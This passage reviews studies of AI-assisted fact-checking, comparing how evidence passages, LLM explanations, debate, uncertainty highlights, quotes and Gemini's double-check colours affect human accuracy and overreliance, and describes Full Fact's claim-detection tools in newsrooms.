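A record of the 2015 sale would show that the sentence about Eastmoor's treatment plant is false, however plainly that sentence is worded. Some tools therefore search for evidence passages and show them to readers to compare with the claim. A tool may also pass the evidence to a language model, which writes a verdict and an explanation. Readers then depend on the search to find the right text and, if they rely on the explanation, on the model to interpret it correctly.

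### One claim from search to explanation

Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, built a system of this kind that searches Wikipedia. One of their test claims, which is true, was that only one spacecraft has visited Neptune and that the planet has more than 13 moons. The system handled it in three steps:

1. **Retrieval.** A search model turns the claim and Wikipedia's paragraphs into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, and looks for the paragraphs whose numbers are most similar to the claim's.
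2. **Passage selection.** The system keeps the ten closest paragraphs, which average 188 words each. One of those for Neptune described a spacecraft passing the planet and its largest moon, Triton.
3. **Verdict and explanation.** ChatGPT receives the ten passages and the claim, with a request to judge whether the claim is true and explain why in a short paragraph. It answered that the claim was true, because Voyager 2 is the only spacecraft to have visited Neptune and the planet has 14 known moons.

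The ten passages contained all the sentences needed to check a claim in 81.5% of cases. ChatGPT's verdict was right 80.4% of the time when all the evidence was there and 67.6% when some was missing. Its overall accuracy was 78.0% with the passages and 59.5% without them. This was the mid-2023 GPT-3.5 version of ChatGPT, which was much weaker than the models of late 2026.

### Explanations were quicker to read but more misleading

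Si and colleagues recruited 80 people through Prolific and divided them into five groups of 16. Each person judged 20 claims, half of them true. The claims, which were based on Wikipedia, were unusually hard because their writers were trying to fool other people.

| What participants saw | Accuracy when ChatGPT's verdict was right | Accuracy when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Claim only | 61% | 49% |
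| Ten passages | 79% | 54% |
| Explanation with verdict | 87% | 35% |
| Two explanations, one for each side | 73% | 56% |
| Passages and explanation with verdict | 87% | 43% |

Overall, people were right 59% of the time unaided, 73% with passages and 74% with an explanation. ChatGPT alone would have been right 78% of the time. Reading the passages took 2.5 minutes per claim, while reading the explanation took one minute.

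Overreliance differed greatly despite the similar totals. People with an explanation accepted ChatGPT's wrong verdicts 65% of the time. Unaided people gave the same wrong answers about 51% of the time, so the explanations made errors more likely on these claims. These figures are imprecise because each person saw only four or five wrong verdicts.

People who read the passages avoided this harm, but their 54% accuracy on the same claims was little better than guessing. This may be partly because the search sometimes missed a crucial sentence, so neither ChatGPT nor the reader had it.

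Si and colleagues conclude that reading the passages is more reliable. Whether it also leads to more correct answers depends on how often the model is right. Compared with passages, explanations raised people's accuracy by 8 percentage points when the model's verdict was right and lowered it by 19 when the verdict was wrong, so explanations lead to more correct answers if the model is right more than about 70% of the time (19/27). If the model were right 95% of the time and these rates held, people would be about 84% accurate with explanations and 78% with passages.

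That projection may be too favourable to explanations, because a better model's remaining mistakes could be harder to notice. When people who saw only an explanation rejected a wrong verdict, their most common reason (40.7%) was that ChatGPT had contradicted itself. In one case, it called a claim about the burial of the judge Charles Evans Hughes false, then gave details that supported the claim. A newer model would probably contradict itself less often, so readers would have fewer signs of a mistake.

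The interface also highlighted the claim's keywords wherever they appeared in the passages and explanations. They marked places where a reader could compare the claim with the evidence, without suggesting that anything was false. One participant reported judging a claim by "summarizing the highlighted areas in the passages". But nobody read the passages without highlights, so the experiment can't show whether the highlights helped.

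### Arguing both sides

The two-sided display in the table is a contrastive explanation. ChatGPT received the same passages with two separate requests, one to explain why the claim was true and one why it was false. Participants saw both answers side by side, with no overall verdict.

ChatGPT's argument that the Neptune claim was false was easy to dismiss. It treated proposals for future missions as visits, and the planet's 14 moons as evidence against "more than 13". Another claim was that the baseball manager Joe Torre ranked third in all-time wins. ChatGPT repeated this ranking when arguing for "true" and correctly placed him fifth when arguing for "false". A reader who knew nothing about baseball could not tell from the two explanations alone which was right.

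Compared with a single explanation, contrastive explanations, which argue both sides, significantly raised accuracy from 35% to 56% on the claims ChatGPT had judged wrongly, but significantly lowered it from 87% to 73% on the others. At these rates, contrastive explanations produce more correct answers only if the model is right less than 60% of the time (21/35). ChatGPT was right 78% of the time, so they reduced overreliance but lowered overall accuracy. Contrastive explanations also did no better than the evidence passages.

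Participants most often chose the side that seemed more convincing (41.8%). In another 26.9% of cases, they noticed that both explanations led to the same answer. ChatGPT sometimes ignored the request to argue the other side, which gave people a useful hint that they would not get from a model that could argue either side well.

In a debate, two models can also respond to each other's arguments. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, tested debate with 68 people who held mainstream or sceptical views about COVID-19. Two copies of GPT-4o argued opposite sides of a claim over three rounds, and the participant could question them. Participants' accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1%. With a single GPT-4o adviser, which argued for a randomly assigned side, it went from 61.4% to 60.0%.

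The single adviser did badly largely because it was designed to be wrong about half the time. People were right about 84% of the time when the adviser was right and 37% when it was wrong, combining the results that Rahman and colleagues report separately for different starting beliefs. The rates for ChatGPT's explanations were similar, at 87% and 35%. If the single adviser's rates held at higher accuracy, an adviser that was right more than about 70% of the time would lead to more correct answers than the debate did.

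Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, used a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.5, and claims about little-known scientific and technological developments. Debate raised people's accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while a single adviser produced no significant change. The researchers had led about half the participants to start with a mistaken belief about the topic. Debate corrected some of these mistakes, but final accuracy was still not far above the 50% expected from guessing. Here too the adviser argued for the true and false sides equally often, so the comparison does not show how debate would compare with an adviser that is usually accurate.

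### Explaining why a model is unsure

A contrastive explanation gives arguments for both sides, even when all the evidence supports one. An uncertainty explanation describes where the evidence agrees or conflicts and how this affects the model's confidence in its verdict. *Explaining Sources of Uncertainty in Automated Fact-Checking* (Sun, Warren and colleagues, 2025) introduces CLUE, a method for writing uncertainty explanations.

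Take the claim that Eastmoor doubled the fluoride in its tap water in March. Suppose a search finds the laboratory report, with 0.7 mg/l in both months, and a residents' newsletter saying that fluoride "rose sharply". CLUE would work as follows:

1. **Measure the uncertainty.** The model gives a probability to each of three answers: the evidence supports the claim, refutes it or does neither. CLUE calculates the entropy of these probabilities, u = −Σ P log P, which is higher when they are more evenly spread. Probabilities of 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01 give about 0.11, while 0.70, 0.20 and 0.10 give about 0.80.
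2. **Find linked phrases.** CLUE uses the model's attention scores to find words that the model connects across two texts, and groups them into pairs of phrases. It does this for the claim and each passage, and for the two passages. It might link "doubled" to the laboratory's two readings.
3. **Label each pair.** A language model labels the phrases as agreeing, disagreeing or unrelated. "Doubled" agrees with "rose sharply" but disagrees with the readings, and the two passages disagree with each other.
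4. **Write the explanation.** The original model receives the three pairs with the highest attention scores and describes how they make it more or less certain.

To test whether the explanations were faithful, Sun and colleagues inserted random adjectives and adverbs into the texts. A faithful explanation should be more likely to mention an inserted word that changed the model's uncertainty a lot. With ordinary prompting, the correlation was slightly negative in every test. CLUE raised it to about 0.10 at best, where 1 would be perfect. The explanations also mentioned at most 44% of the phrase pairs the model had received. Readers therefore can't assume that CLUE's explanations give the real or complete reasons for a model's doubt.

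### Eight claims with the evidence one click away

In *Show me the evidence*, the same four researchers then tested whether these explanations improve people's decisions (Warren, Sun and colleagues, 2026). They recruited 208 people through Prolific and showed each of them eight claims from fact-checking websites. Each claim came with a verdict from Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, a mid-sized open model, and the model's certainty as a percentage. Participants could click two boxes to read the evidence behind the verdict.

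One group of 70 also received uncertainty explanations made with CLUE. A group of 69 received written reasons for the verdict, and another 69 received only a sentence restating the verdict and certainty. The researchers lightly edited the explanations for consistency. They chose the claims so that half the verdicts were wrong. Participants had five minutes per claim to decide whether to use the prediction or do more research.

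| Explanation | Used the prediction when it was right | Used it when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty explanation | 71.43% | 32.14% |
| Reasons for the verdict | 76.09% | 39.49% |
| None | 72.83% | 35.51% |
| All participants | 73.44% | 35.70% |

People used correct predictions about twice as often as incorrect ones. The type of explanation made no significant difference, although a group of about 70 is too small to rule out a modest effect.

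Some uncertainty explanations were probably too poor to help. For example, the evidence contradicted a claim that a windmill might never generate as much energy as went into building it, but the explanation cited the similarity between "expended to" and "invested in building" as a reason to doubt the verdict of "false". Those phrases show only that the texts are about the same subject. Another explanation attributed quotations to the wrong evidence document. Participants had mixed opinions of the uncertainty explanations, and one called some of them "very contradictory".

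### How often people open the evidence

Without a written explanation, 83% of participants opened all the evidence documents, compared with 55% with an uncertainty explanation and 57% with reasons for the verdict. Many people seem to have treated the explanation as a summary and skipped some of the evidence. People who trusted the system less were more likely to report using the evidence in their decisions. Opening a document doesn't prove that someone read it, but only three of the 208 participants opened none.

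People open evidence much less often when it is behind a link. Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, gave 308 people four chatbot answers with links to sources, and 189 never clicked a link. In *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References* (2026), a comparison of several chatbots, ChatGPT had the highest click rate, at about 12%. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (2026) found that when Google searches produced an AI-written summary, only 1% of page visits led to a click on a source cited in the summary.

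These percentages count different things, such as people and page visits, so the exact gaps between them mean little. Warren and colleagues plausibly suggest that evidence is easier to use when it appears on the same page, but their participants also had instructions that pointed out the evidence boxes and were paid to evaluate the claims. Someone searching for a recipe or an opening time may have no reason to check a source.

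### Does evidence protect against overreliance?

Warren and colleagues conclude that access to evidence let people evaluate the machine's output successfully, whatever explanation they received, and that explanations need not cause overreliance when evidence is available. But every group could open the evidence, so the experiment doesn't show what the evidence contributed.

The answer options may explain some of the low overreliance. In early trials, the researchers asked whether each claim was true or false, and people often read the evidence and ignored the machine. The researchers then changed the question to draw attention back to the machine's prediction. The new option, "do more research", was a safe choice that required no research. Someone who chose it every time would never have followed a wrong verdict, but would not have judged any claims either. So the 35.70% is not comparable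 with the 65% in the ChatGPT experiment, where people had to answer true or false.

Anyone who read the evidence could also easily catch the wrong verdicts. The model accepted the claim that all tea bags contain harmful microplastics, although one document included the words "not all tea bags". It accepted the claim that Cristiano Ronaldo was the only European captain without a rainbow armband at Euro 2020, although the evidence placed him "among many other captains who wore normal armbands". It rejected the claim that few parts of Northern Ireland have less woodland than Lagan Valley, although a document stated that this was fair to say. In these cases the search found the right evidence, but the model misread it. Evidence helps readers much less when the search misses the crucial text or finds a false report.

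Even with such clear contradictions available, people used wrong predictions more than a third of the time. The certainty percentage also influenced them, although it was useless as a guide because Warren and colleagues had balanced the claims so that high-certainty verdicts were wrong as often as low-certainty ones. People used 62.62% of high-certainty predictions and 46.51% of low-certainty ones.

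Participants also had an easier job than ordinary readers because they did not have to judge the sources. The researchers hid the sources' names to avoid bias and told participants to assume that all the evidence was reasonably reliable. Some participants tried to work out the sources anyway, or treated statistics as a sign of credibility. The wording of the tea-bag documents revealed that they came from companies selling plastic-free tea bags. Outside an experiment, a reader should be wary of such evidence. Professional fact-checkers stressed the need to assess sources when Warren and colleagues interviewed them for a study published in 2025.

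Experiments that compare people with and without evidence are a better test. In the ChatGPT experiment, when ChatGPT's verdict was wrong, people who saw only its explanation were right 35% of the time, compared with 43% for people who also saw evidence passages. Si and colleagues write in their introduction that adding passages significantly reduced overreliance, but the difference was not significant in their own test (p = 0.15). With 16 people per group, the experiment could easily have missed a real benefit.

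Kim and colleagues used a larger sample and varied links and explanations separately. Each participant answered eight factual questions with help from a fictional chatbot that was wrong half the time.

| Chatbot's response | Agreed when it was right | Agreed when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Answer and links | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Answer and explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
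| Answer, explanation and links | 79.9% | 76.9% |

Links reduced agreement with wrong answers by 10 points without an explanation and by about 6 with one. They also slightly increased agreement with right answers. This is good evidence that sources can reduce overreliance, but people still accepted most of the wrong answers. Kim and colleagues had chosen questions that most people in a pilot test got wrong unaided, which made this more likely.

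When the chatbot was wrong, people who clicked on a link answered correctly 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who had links but did not click. The people who clicked may have been more careful to begin with. Even their accuracy was low, although the links were real and mostly led to accurate, relevant pages. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), a paper from Google DeepMind, reports a similar advantage for showing evidence without a verdict, which helped people when the machine was right and did not hurt them when it was wrong.

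Unchecked evidence can also make an answer more persuasive. In an experiment with 4,927 Americans, Li and Aral (2025), in *Human Trust in AI Search*, found that reference links increased trust in AI-written search answers, and that broken or invented links did so just as much as valid ones. Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, found that even randomly chosen citations increased trust, while people who checked the citations trusted the answers less. Both experiments measured trust, not accuracy, so they don't show how often people accepted a false answer. But a citation that nobody opens may increase reliance much as the random highlights on hotel reviews did.

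## Evidence quotes for people checking AI-written sentences

Readers don't need to click on a link if the relevant words of a source are quoted on the page. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested such quotes in *Human-AI Complementarity*, which they released in October 2025 and later revised. Their participants checked sentences that Google's chatbot Gemini had written for real users in late 2023 and early 2024, when it was still called Bard.

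AI companies use human ratings like these to train and evaluate their models. If raters miss false statements, training can reward a model for merely sounding right. Three trained checkers rated each of the 1,918 sentences in the test set as accurate or inaccurate, and their majority rating counted as the correct answer.

### How the assistant checks a sentence

The researchers built an assistant by training Gemini 1.5 Pro, a 2024 model, on examples that people had written by hand. It works in five steps, which they illustrate with a statement that strawberries are a good source of vitamin C:

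1. **Split.** The assistant divides the sentence into factual claims. Here there are two: strawberries contain vitamin C, and the amount is a significant share of what a person needs each day.
2. **Search.** It searches the web for text that supports or contradicts each claim.
3. **Select quotes.** It copies the most relevant passages word for word. One states that adults need 40 mg of vitamin C a day, and another that 100 g of raw strawberries contain 58.8 mg.
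4. **Reason.** It explains, claim by claim, what the quotes imply.
5. **Judge.** It rates each claim and then the whole sentence, which counts as accurate only if every claim does.

A separate program rejects any output whose quotes don't match the search results exactly. The assistant therefore can't invent a quote, though it can choose an irrelevant one or take one from a bad website.

The strawberry example also shows why the quotes may be worth reading. A third quote puts the vitamin C in fresh strawberries at 5 to 50 mg per 100 g, but the assistant ignores it in its reasoning about the second claim. At the bottom of that range, 100 g would supply only an eighth of an adult's daily need. A reader can notice this disagreement only by reading the quotes.

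### Sending the doubtful sentences to people

To estimate the assistant's confidence, the researchers ran it 50 times on each sentence and discarded badly formatted outputs, which left about 33 per sentence on average. The most common judgement became the verdict, and the share of outputs with that judgement became the confidence. For example, if 20 of 33 outputs contain the judgement "accurate", the verdict is "accurate" with a confidence of 20/33, or 0.61.

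Jain and colleagues accepted the machine's verdict when its confidence was above 0.62 and gave the other sentences to people. Under this rule, the sentence with 20 matching outputs goes to a person. One more matching output would raise the confidence to 0.64, and the machine's verdict would stand without a person checking it.

In the first round, 475 people recruited through Prolific checked sentences without the assistant, though they could search the web. Individuals were right 75.1% of the time, compared with 87.7% for the machine. But on the 280 low-confidence sentences, the machine was right only 60.5% of the time, compared with 71.3% for a majority vote of each sentence's raters. Using the majority votes for those 280 sentences and the machine's verdicts for the rest gave 89.3% accuracy overall, significantly better than the machine alone.

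People saw only the 280 sentences the machine was unsure about, which limited how much they could improve accuracy. The machine made about 236 mistakes, of which about 111 were in those sentences. The other 125, more than half, came with high confidence, so no person saw them. Even if people had judged every doubtful sentence correctly, overall accuracy would have been about 93.5%.

The gain from 87.7% to 89.3% is also probably a little too high. The researchers picked 0.62 because it gave some of the best results on these same sentences, and they acknowledge that they had no separate set for choosing it.

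### Quotes with and without a judgement

Jain and colleagues next tested what to show the people who receive the doubtful sentences. They ran ten experiments at the same time, each with a different group of about 72 people. One group had no help. Another saw only the assistant's search results, and a third saw search results with the selected quotes. A "debate" group saw two complete outputs, one arguing that the sentence was accurate and one that it was inaccurate. The other six groups saw different combinations of the quotes and reasoning, the judgements and the confidence score, ranging from only the overall judgement to the full output.

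Quotes with search results were the only help that significantly improved accuracy. The table compares them with no help and with a display that added the assistant's reasoning and judgements:

| Help | Machine right | Machine wrong | All 280 sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.3% | 61.5% | 67.3% |
| Search results and quotes | 79.3% | 64.0% | 73.3% |
| Search results, quotes, reasoning and judgements | 86% | about 45% | 69.8% |

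These are averages for individuals, not majority votes. One figure caption in the paper puts unaided accuracy at 69.3%, but the statistical appendix gives 67.3%, which also fits the split between right and wrong verdicts. The paper doesn't state the 45% in the text. It follows from the other two numbers in that row, because the machine was right on 60.5% of these sentences:

(69.8 − 0.605 × 86) / 0.395 ≈ 45

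Quotes raised people's accuracy by 8 points when the machine was right. When it was wrong, people who saw quotes were 2.5 points more accurate than people without help, but the difference was not significant. Quotes can be useful even when the verdict is wrong, since the machine may find the right passage and then misread it.

Adding the machine's reasoning and judgements to the quotes helped people most when the machine was right and hurt them most when it was wrong. Compared with quotes alone, this raised accuracy by about 7 points when the machine was right and lowered it by about 19 when it was wrong. At those rates, people would give more correct answers overall only if the machine were right more than about 73% of the time (19/26), which is close to the 70% break-even point between explanations and passages in the ChatGPT experiment. Judgements did badly here partly because the researchers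 had selected sentences on which the machine was often wrong. On sentences where the machine was confident, showing its judgement might help people more than quotes would, but the machine alone would be more accurate than people shown its judgement.

The evidence for quotes is weaker than it looks in the table. The p-value was 0.023, and with nine kinds of help to compare, one p-value that low could be due to chance. Quotes did significantly better than only two of the other eight kinds of help, the debate and the judgement with a confidence score. In a further test, the researchers offered a bonus worth an hour's pay to people who got at least 80% right. Accuracy was then 68.9% without help and 72.4% with quotes, and the difference was no longer significant. Even with the bonus, people still followed wrong judgements.

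### When the checkers have had practice

These ten experiments had too few ratings per sentence for useful majority votes, so Jain and colleagues ran another round in which 264 people saw search results and quotes. Their majority vote was right on 84.5% of the 280 doubtful sentences. Combining these votes with the machine's verdicts on the other sentences raised overall accuracy to 91.3%, a significant improvement over 89.3%.

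But this round was open to people who had taken part before, and the 89.3% came from the first round, so the two groups differed in experience as well as in whether they saw quotes.

A later round with the same pool of people suggests that experience mattered. Unaided individuals were right on 82.7% of all sentences, up from 75.1%, and on 74.1% of the doubtful ones, up from 67.3%. The combined system reached 90.3% with unaided people and 90.5% with people who saw quotes. About half of the earlier two-point gain therefore appeared without quotes, even though the later round collected fewer ratings per sentence.

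Quotes no longer made a significant difference for these more experienced people. The full output, with judgements and confidence, significantly lowered their accuracy on the doubtful sentences, from 74.1% to 70.0%. The same display had made no significant difference overall for the less experienced people.

Most of the experiments on highlights and explanations tested people in a single session, often on an unfamiliar task, so their results may apply better to newcomers than to people who check claims every week. Newcomers have little skill to lose by following a machine, as the hotel-review participants showed, but practised people can do worse if they drop a sound judgement to follow it. A tool that passes a one-session test could therefore become useless or harmful to its regular users.

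The later round doesn't isolate the effect of practice, though, because nobody assigned people to practise. Those who kept returning may have been better at the task from the start, and some may have remembered sentences from earlier rounds. Researchers could separate these explanations by giving randomly chosen people several weeks of practice and then comparing them with beginners on new sentences.

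The accuracy figures are also for a 2024 assistant checking the output of an even older chatbot. A better model would leave fewer doubtful sentences for people to check.

### Colouring the doubtful phrases

Quotes appear next to a text, and the reader has to work out which part each one is about. Another approach is to colour the doubtful words in a chatbot's answer. In *Highlight All the Phrases*, Do, Ostrand and colleagues (2025) tested several versions of this in two experiments with 208 IBM employees.

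The first experiment used a question about Beyoncé's films. *Facilitating Human-LLM Collaboration through Factuality Scores and Source Attributions* (Do, Dugan and colleagues, 2024), an earlier account of the same experiment, includes the answer that participants saw. The answer swapped the years of two films and listed Foxxy Cleopatra, the character Beyoncé played, as a co-star. A Wikipedia passage with the correct facts appeared beside it. Participants rated the plain answer first and then six marked versions. Some coloured everything on a scale from red for false to green for true, some coloured only the doubtful parts, and some added numerical scores. Each style had two versions, one scoring whole phrases and the other scoring smaller units, mostly single words.

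People preferred the version that coloured every phrase. In the first experiment, it raised their trust in the system from 2.63 to 3.31 on a seven-point scale, and their rating of how easy the answer was to check from 4.29 to 4.74. In the second experiment, which used a medical question and a workplace one, trust rose again, but the small gain in ease was not significant. Checking felt harder with every word coloured than with no colours. The abstract mentions only the gain in ease.

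Neither experiment measured whether people found more errors, because participants rated designs and never had to decide which statements were false. The colours were also more reliable than a real tool's would be. The researchers assigned the scores by hand in the first experiment, and in the second they calculated them by comparing the faulty answer with a correct version, which no real tool would have.

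Do and colleagues suggest that the colours helped people adjust their trust appropriately. People who had rated the plain answer as accurate trusted the system less after seeing the colours, and people who had noticed its errors trusted it more. But people who give unusually high or low ratings tend to give more average ones the next time, so some of this pattern would appear even if the colours had no effect. Only 17 people in the first experiment and 13 in the second had rated the plain answer as accurate.

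The 2024 paper also reports that highlighting the Wikipedia passages behind the answer raised trust from 2.63 to 3.23 but lowered the rating for ease of checking from 4.29 to 3.81. Numbered references had similar effects. Participants always saw these designs last, after six versions that pointed out the errors for them, so these designs may have seemed less helpful than they would have alone.

Trust can rise when readers have less to check. In *Hide or Highlight*, Do and Geyer (2025) report an experiment with 148 people in which two strategies, which they call opaque and ambiguity, led to more trust than the others tested. They discuss this as a possible benefit of hiding content that is probably less factual.

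### Do the colours help people find errors?

Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues (2023), in *Comparing Traditional and LLM-based Search for Consumer Choice*, measured people's decisions rather than their opinions. They asked 120 people to use a search tool based on GPT-3 to choose between pairs of cars by comparing cargo space with length. One group saw answers without colored marks. A second saw each measurement in red if the model had given it a probability of 50% or less, and in green otherwise. A third saw only the red marks.

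All three groups did well on the first two pairs, for which the tool usually gave correct figures. On the third pair, it often gave a wrong figure for cargo space. Only 26% of people who saw no colours chose the right car, compared with 58% of those who saw red and green marks and 53% of those who saw only red marks. Both differences from the plain version were significant. The marks helped mainly by prompting people to search again. The three groups rated the tool's reliability similarly, so the benefit would not have shown up in a survey.

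This is good evidence that a correctly placed mark can help people find an error, but the researchers arranged the task so that marks would be correctly placed. They gave the model the true measurements for every search except the first one on the third pair. Red marks therefore tended to fall on wrong numbers, and anyone who searched again got the right ones. The experiment had no task designed to show a wrong number in green, and a green mark on a wrong number might have made people less likely to check it.

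Word probabilities are less useful when researchers don't plant the errors. A model may give a correct word a low probability because a synonym would also fit, and it may give a false word a high probability. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, gave 192 people eight hard medical questions with answers from GPT-4o-mini, half of them wrong. One group saw a heatmap in which darker red marked words the model was less certain about. This group agreed with the model more often than people who saw no uncertainty marks, but was not reliably more accurate.

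Neither a single uncertainty score for the whole answer nor separate scores for each step of the argument increased agreement, and both made people less confident in their own answers. The step scores also led people to do fewer web searches and open fewer of the links provided. Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that the difficulty of the questions may explain why accuracy didn't improve. But people who stop checking because of the uncertainty scores are relying on more output from the same model instead of an independent source.

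Some highlights mark what an answer is based on instead of what is doubtful. *HoT* (2025) describes a method where a model tags facts in a question and the matching parts of its answer. The tags helped people recognise correct answers but tended to make them accept wrong ones. The researchers then had another model rate each tag, so that a tool could fade the weak ones. In wrong answers, 13.8% of tags received a low rating, compared with 6.0% in correct answers. Fading those tags might help a little, but 73.0% of the tags in wrong answers still received a high rating and would have stayed bright.

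Highlights can also make people doubt too much. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2024) compared several ways of discouraging overreliance. Highlighting uncertain text was the only one that people rated significantly worse than the ordinary display in every category. The researchers suspect that their version of the highlighting made people too unsure. *When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026) summarises earlier research in which such highlights reduced overreliance but also led people to reject more correct answers.

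Warren, Eser and colleagues tested labels, percentages and source information instead of coloured phrases in an experiment with 5,151 people. These had small effects on how accurate and trustworthy an answer seemed, and the effects disappeared once people learned whether the answer was right. In interviews, people understood "confidence" in different ways. One person took high confidence to mean that the system had already checked its answer, and said, "So I wouldn't need to do that".

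### Gemini's double-check feature

Gemini has offered a double-check feature that people could interpret in a similar way. When a user runs it on a response, Gemini searches the web and colours statements green or orange. Google explains on its help page that green means the search found content that is probably similar to the statement. The link beside it isn't necessarily the source Gemini used. Orange means the search found content that is probably different, or found nothing relevant. No colour means there was too little information to evaluate the passage.

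The colours don't show whether a statement is true. A false statement can turn green because many websites repeat it, and orange can mark a true statement that few websites mention. Orange can also mean either that the search found a contradiction, which is a reason to doubt the statement, or that it found nothing, which often isn't.

Microsoft's *Google Gemini*, an entry in a collection of design examples, presents the feature as a good way to show how well a system works. It describes a progress display that ends with "Check completed", which could easily suggest that no further checking is necessary. There seems to be no published experiment on how the feature affects readers' accuracy.

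In *Artificial intelligence–powered chatbots for oral anticancer drug patient information*, Sametinger, Maas and colleagues (2026) tested the colours themselves. In June 2024, they asked Gemini four questions patients might have about each of 20 cancer drugs, asking each one three times. They then double-checked the 231 answers and compared the coloured passages with fact sheets from a specialist centre.

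| Colour | Passages | Covered by the fact sheets | True | False |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green | 1,842 | 985 | 981 | 4 |
| Orange | 305 | 185 | 185 | 0 |

Green and orange passages were both almost always true. On the passages that Sametinger and colleagues could check, a patient who believed the green text and distrusted the orange would have rejected 185 true statements and accepted all four false ones. But the answers contained very few errors, so the feature had little chance to help. The fact sheets also didn't cover 120 of the orange passages, some of which may have been false. Gemini and Google Search have changed since 2024, and the colours may work better now or on topics where the chatbot makes more mistakes.

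## How professional fact-checkers use machine flags

Professional fact-checkers have different needs from the general chatbot users Gemini's double-check colours are for, because fact-checkers must pick a few claims from an enormous supply and then defend each conclusion in public. Machine flags can help at several points in that work.

### From choosing a claim to publishing a verdict

Researchers usually divide fact-checking into four stages: choosing a claim, searching for evidence, deciding on a verdict, and writing it up (Warren, Shklovski and Augenstein, 2025, *Show Me the Work*). A fact-checker who saw the Eastmoor fluoride story spreading would first consider whether the claim is checkable and could do harm, and look for earlier checks of it. Then they would ask the water laboratory for its readings and the publisher for the "shocking documents". Colleagues and editors would review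 the draft, and the published article would link to the laboratory's report so that readers could repeat the check.

A wrong mark has different consequences at each point:

| Task | What a machine can mark | Cost of a false alarm | Cost of a miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing a claim | Sentences that seem worth checking | Someone spends a few seconds dismissing it | Nobody may ever check the claim |
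| Finding earlier checks | A published check of the same claim | An old verdict ends up on a different claim | Someone repeats finished work |
| Searching for evidence | Passages that bear on the claim | Someone reads irrelevant text | The verdict rests on incomplete evidence |
| Deciding on a verdict | Emotive wording or signs of machine authorship | An accurate text looks suspicious | A calmly worded falsehood looks safe |

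Fact-checkers can dismiss a false alarm they see on the screen, but they don't see a claim the machine misses, because nobody reads the transcript.

### Finding claims among a third of a million sentences

Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, builds tools that more than 40 organisations in 30 countries were using by early 2025. According to Full Fact's *How AI can help fact checkers* (2025), the software collects text from newspapers, broadcasts, online videos, social media and parliamentary records. It tags each article with a topic, identifies the claims and who is making them, and scores each claim for checkworthiness, or how likely it is to be worth checking. Every morning, staff see the top claims under each topic. For long videos, a generative model picks out extracts that contain specific health claims, advice or emotive language. In one case, this led staff to vaccine misinformation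 in a two-hour podcast.

Full Fact does not use its models to judge whether a claim is true. In February 2025 it considered no model reliable enough for that, but the models available then were much weaker than those of late 2026.

Another of its tools looks for repeats of claims that Full Fact has already checked. At first it compared sentences only by overall meaning, much like the Wikipedia search in the ChatGPT experiment, and it often confused different people or places. It would rate a sentence about fluoride in Eastmoor as almost the same as one about fluoride in the next town, though only one might be true. The developers added software that recognises names and parts of speech, then trained a neural network to estimate the probability that two sentences make the same claim.

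On a typical weekday, the tools process about a third of a million sentences, so even a low error rate creates a lot of work. Suppose that 300 of 333,000 sentences deserve a check, and that a detector marks 90% of those and wrongly marks 1% of the rest:

right marks: 0.90 × 300 = 270

wrong marks: 0.01 × 332,700 = 3,327

Only 7.5% of the marked sentences would be worth checking, and reading all 3,597 at ten seconds each would take ten hours. A stricter threshold would shorten the list but raise the number of important claims missed above the current 30. Ranking the claims doesn't avoid this trade-off, because a claim in 200th place is still missed if the team stops reading at 100. Since a false alarm takes seconds to read and a miss might let a dangerous health claim spread for weeks, it makes sense to accept many false alarms for each miss avoided, as long as staff keep reading the list.

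An experiment in *Fact-Check Your Information (FYI)* (Nguyen-Truong, Du and colleagues, 2026) gives some idea of how much a detector might leave unmarked. In it, 22 members of the public used a browser extension to check an article's statistical claims against the original data. The AI detector marked 88 claims and participants added 73 by hand, 45% of the total. That isn't a miss rate, because some participants preferred to start by hand, and some claims they marked may not have been worth checking.

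### Reports from newsrooms

Field evidence on claim detection is mostly about speed. *Strengthening Arab fact checking* (Full Fact, 2026) reports on a pilot in which more than 25 members of the Arab Fact-Checking Network used Full Fact's tools. Fifteen completed surveys before and after the pilot, and the results reflect use in 2024. Thirteen of the 15 organisations said the tools significantly sped up their work, and 13 could monitor more outlets. Twelve could check speeches live, including seven that could not before. Before the pilot, only one organisation spent less than an hour a day on media monitoring. Afterwards, eight could extract claims from speeches and interviews in under an hour.

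The toolmaker compiled these figures from users' self-reports. There was no comparison group, and the results leave out at least ten organisations that used the tools. Organisations that found the tools useless may have been less likely to fill in a second survey. Network members published more than 145 fact-checks with the tools' help over four months, or about one and a half per organisation per month if all 25 took part. Full Fact doesn't estimate how many they would have published without the tools. The members lost access after Google cut funding in 2025, and many said their work suffered, but there are no figures on how much.

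Evidence about missed claims is weaker still. News Machines' *How Full Fact scales human fact checking with AI*, a newsletter article, quotes Full Fact's senior data scientist, David Corney, telling German media executives in June 2025 that "we also don't miss things which are important". The tool found a misreported prostate cancer study, which led the study's author and a newspaper to issue corrections, but such successes don't show how many important claims it missed. To estimate that number, someone would have to read a random sample of low-scoring sentences and count how many deserved a check. Neither the newsletter nor the Arab survey reports such a count.

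The International Fact-Checking Network's *State of the Fact-Checkers Report 2025* (2026) covers more organisations but gives less detail about each tool. In February 2026, 141 organisations in 71 countries responded to its survey. More than half (53.3%) had integrated AI tools into their work, and 5.1% used no AI, down from 20% a year earlier. The most common use was research or information gathering (77.4%). Barriers included a lack of reliable tools (named by 44.5%) and poor support for languages other than English (36.5%). Most (73%) expected AI to play a supporting role over the next three years, while the share expecting it to take the lead fell from 12.9% to 5.8%.

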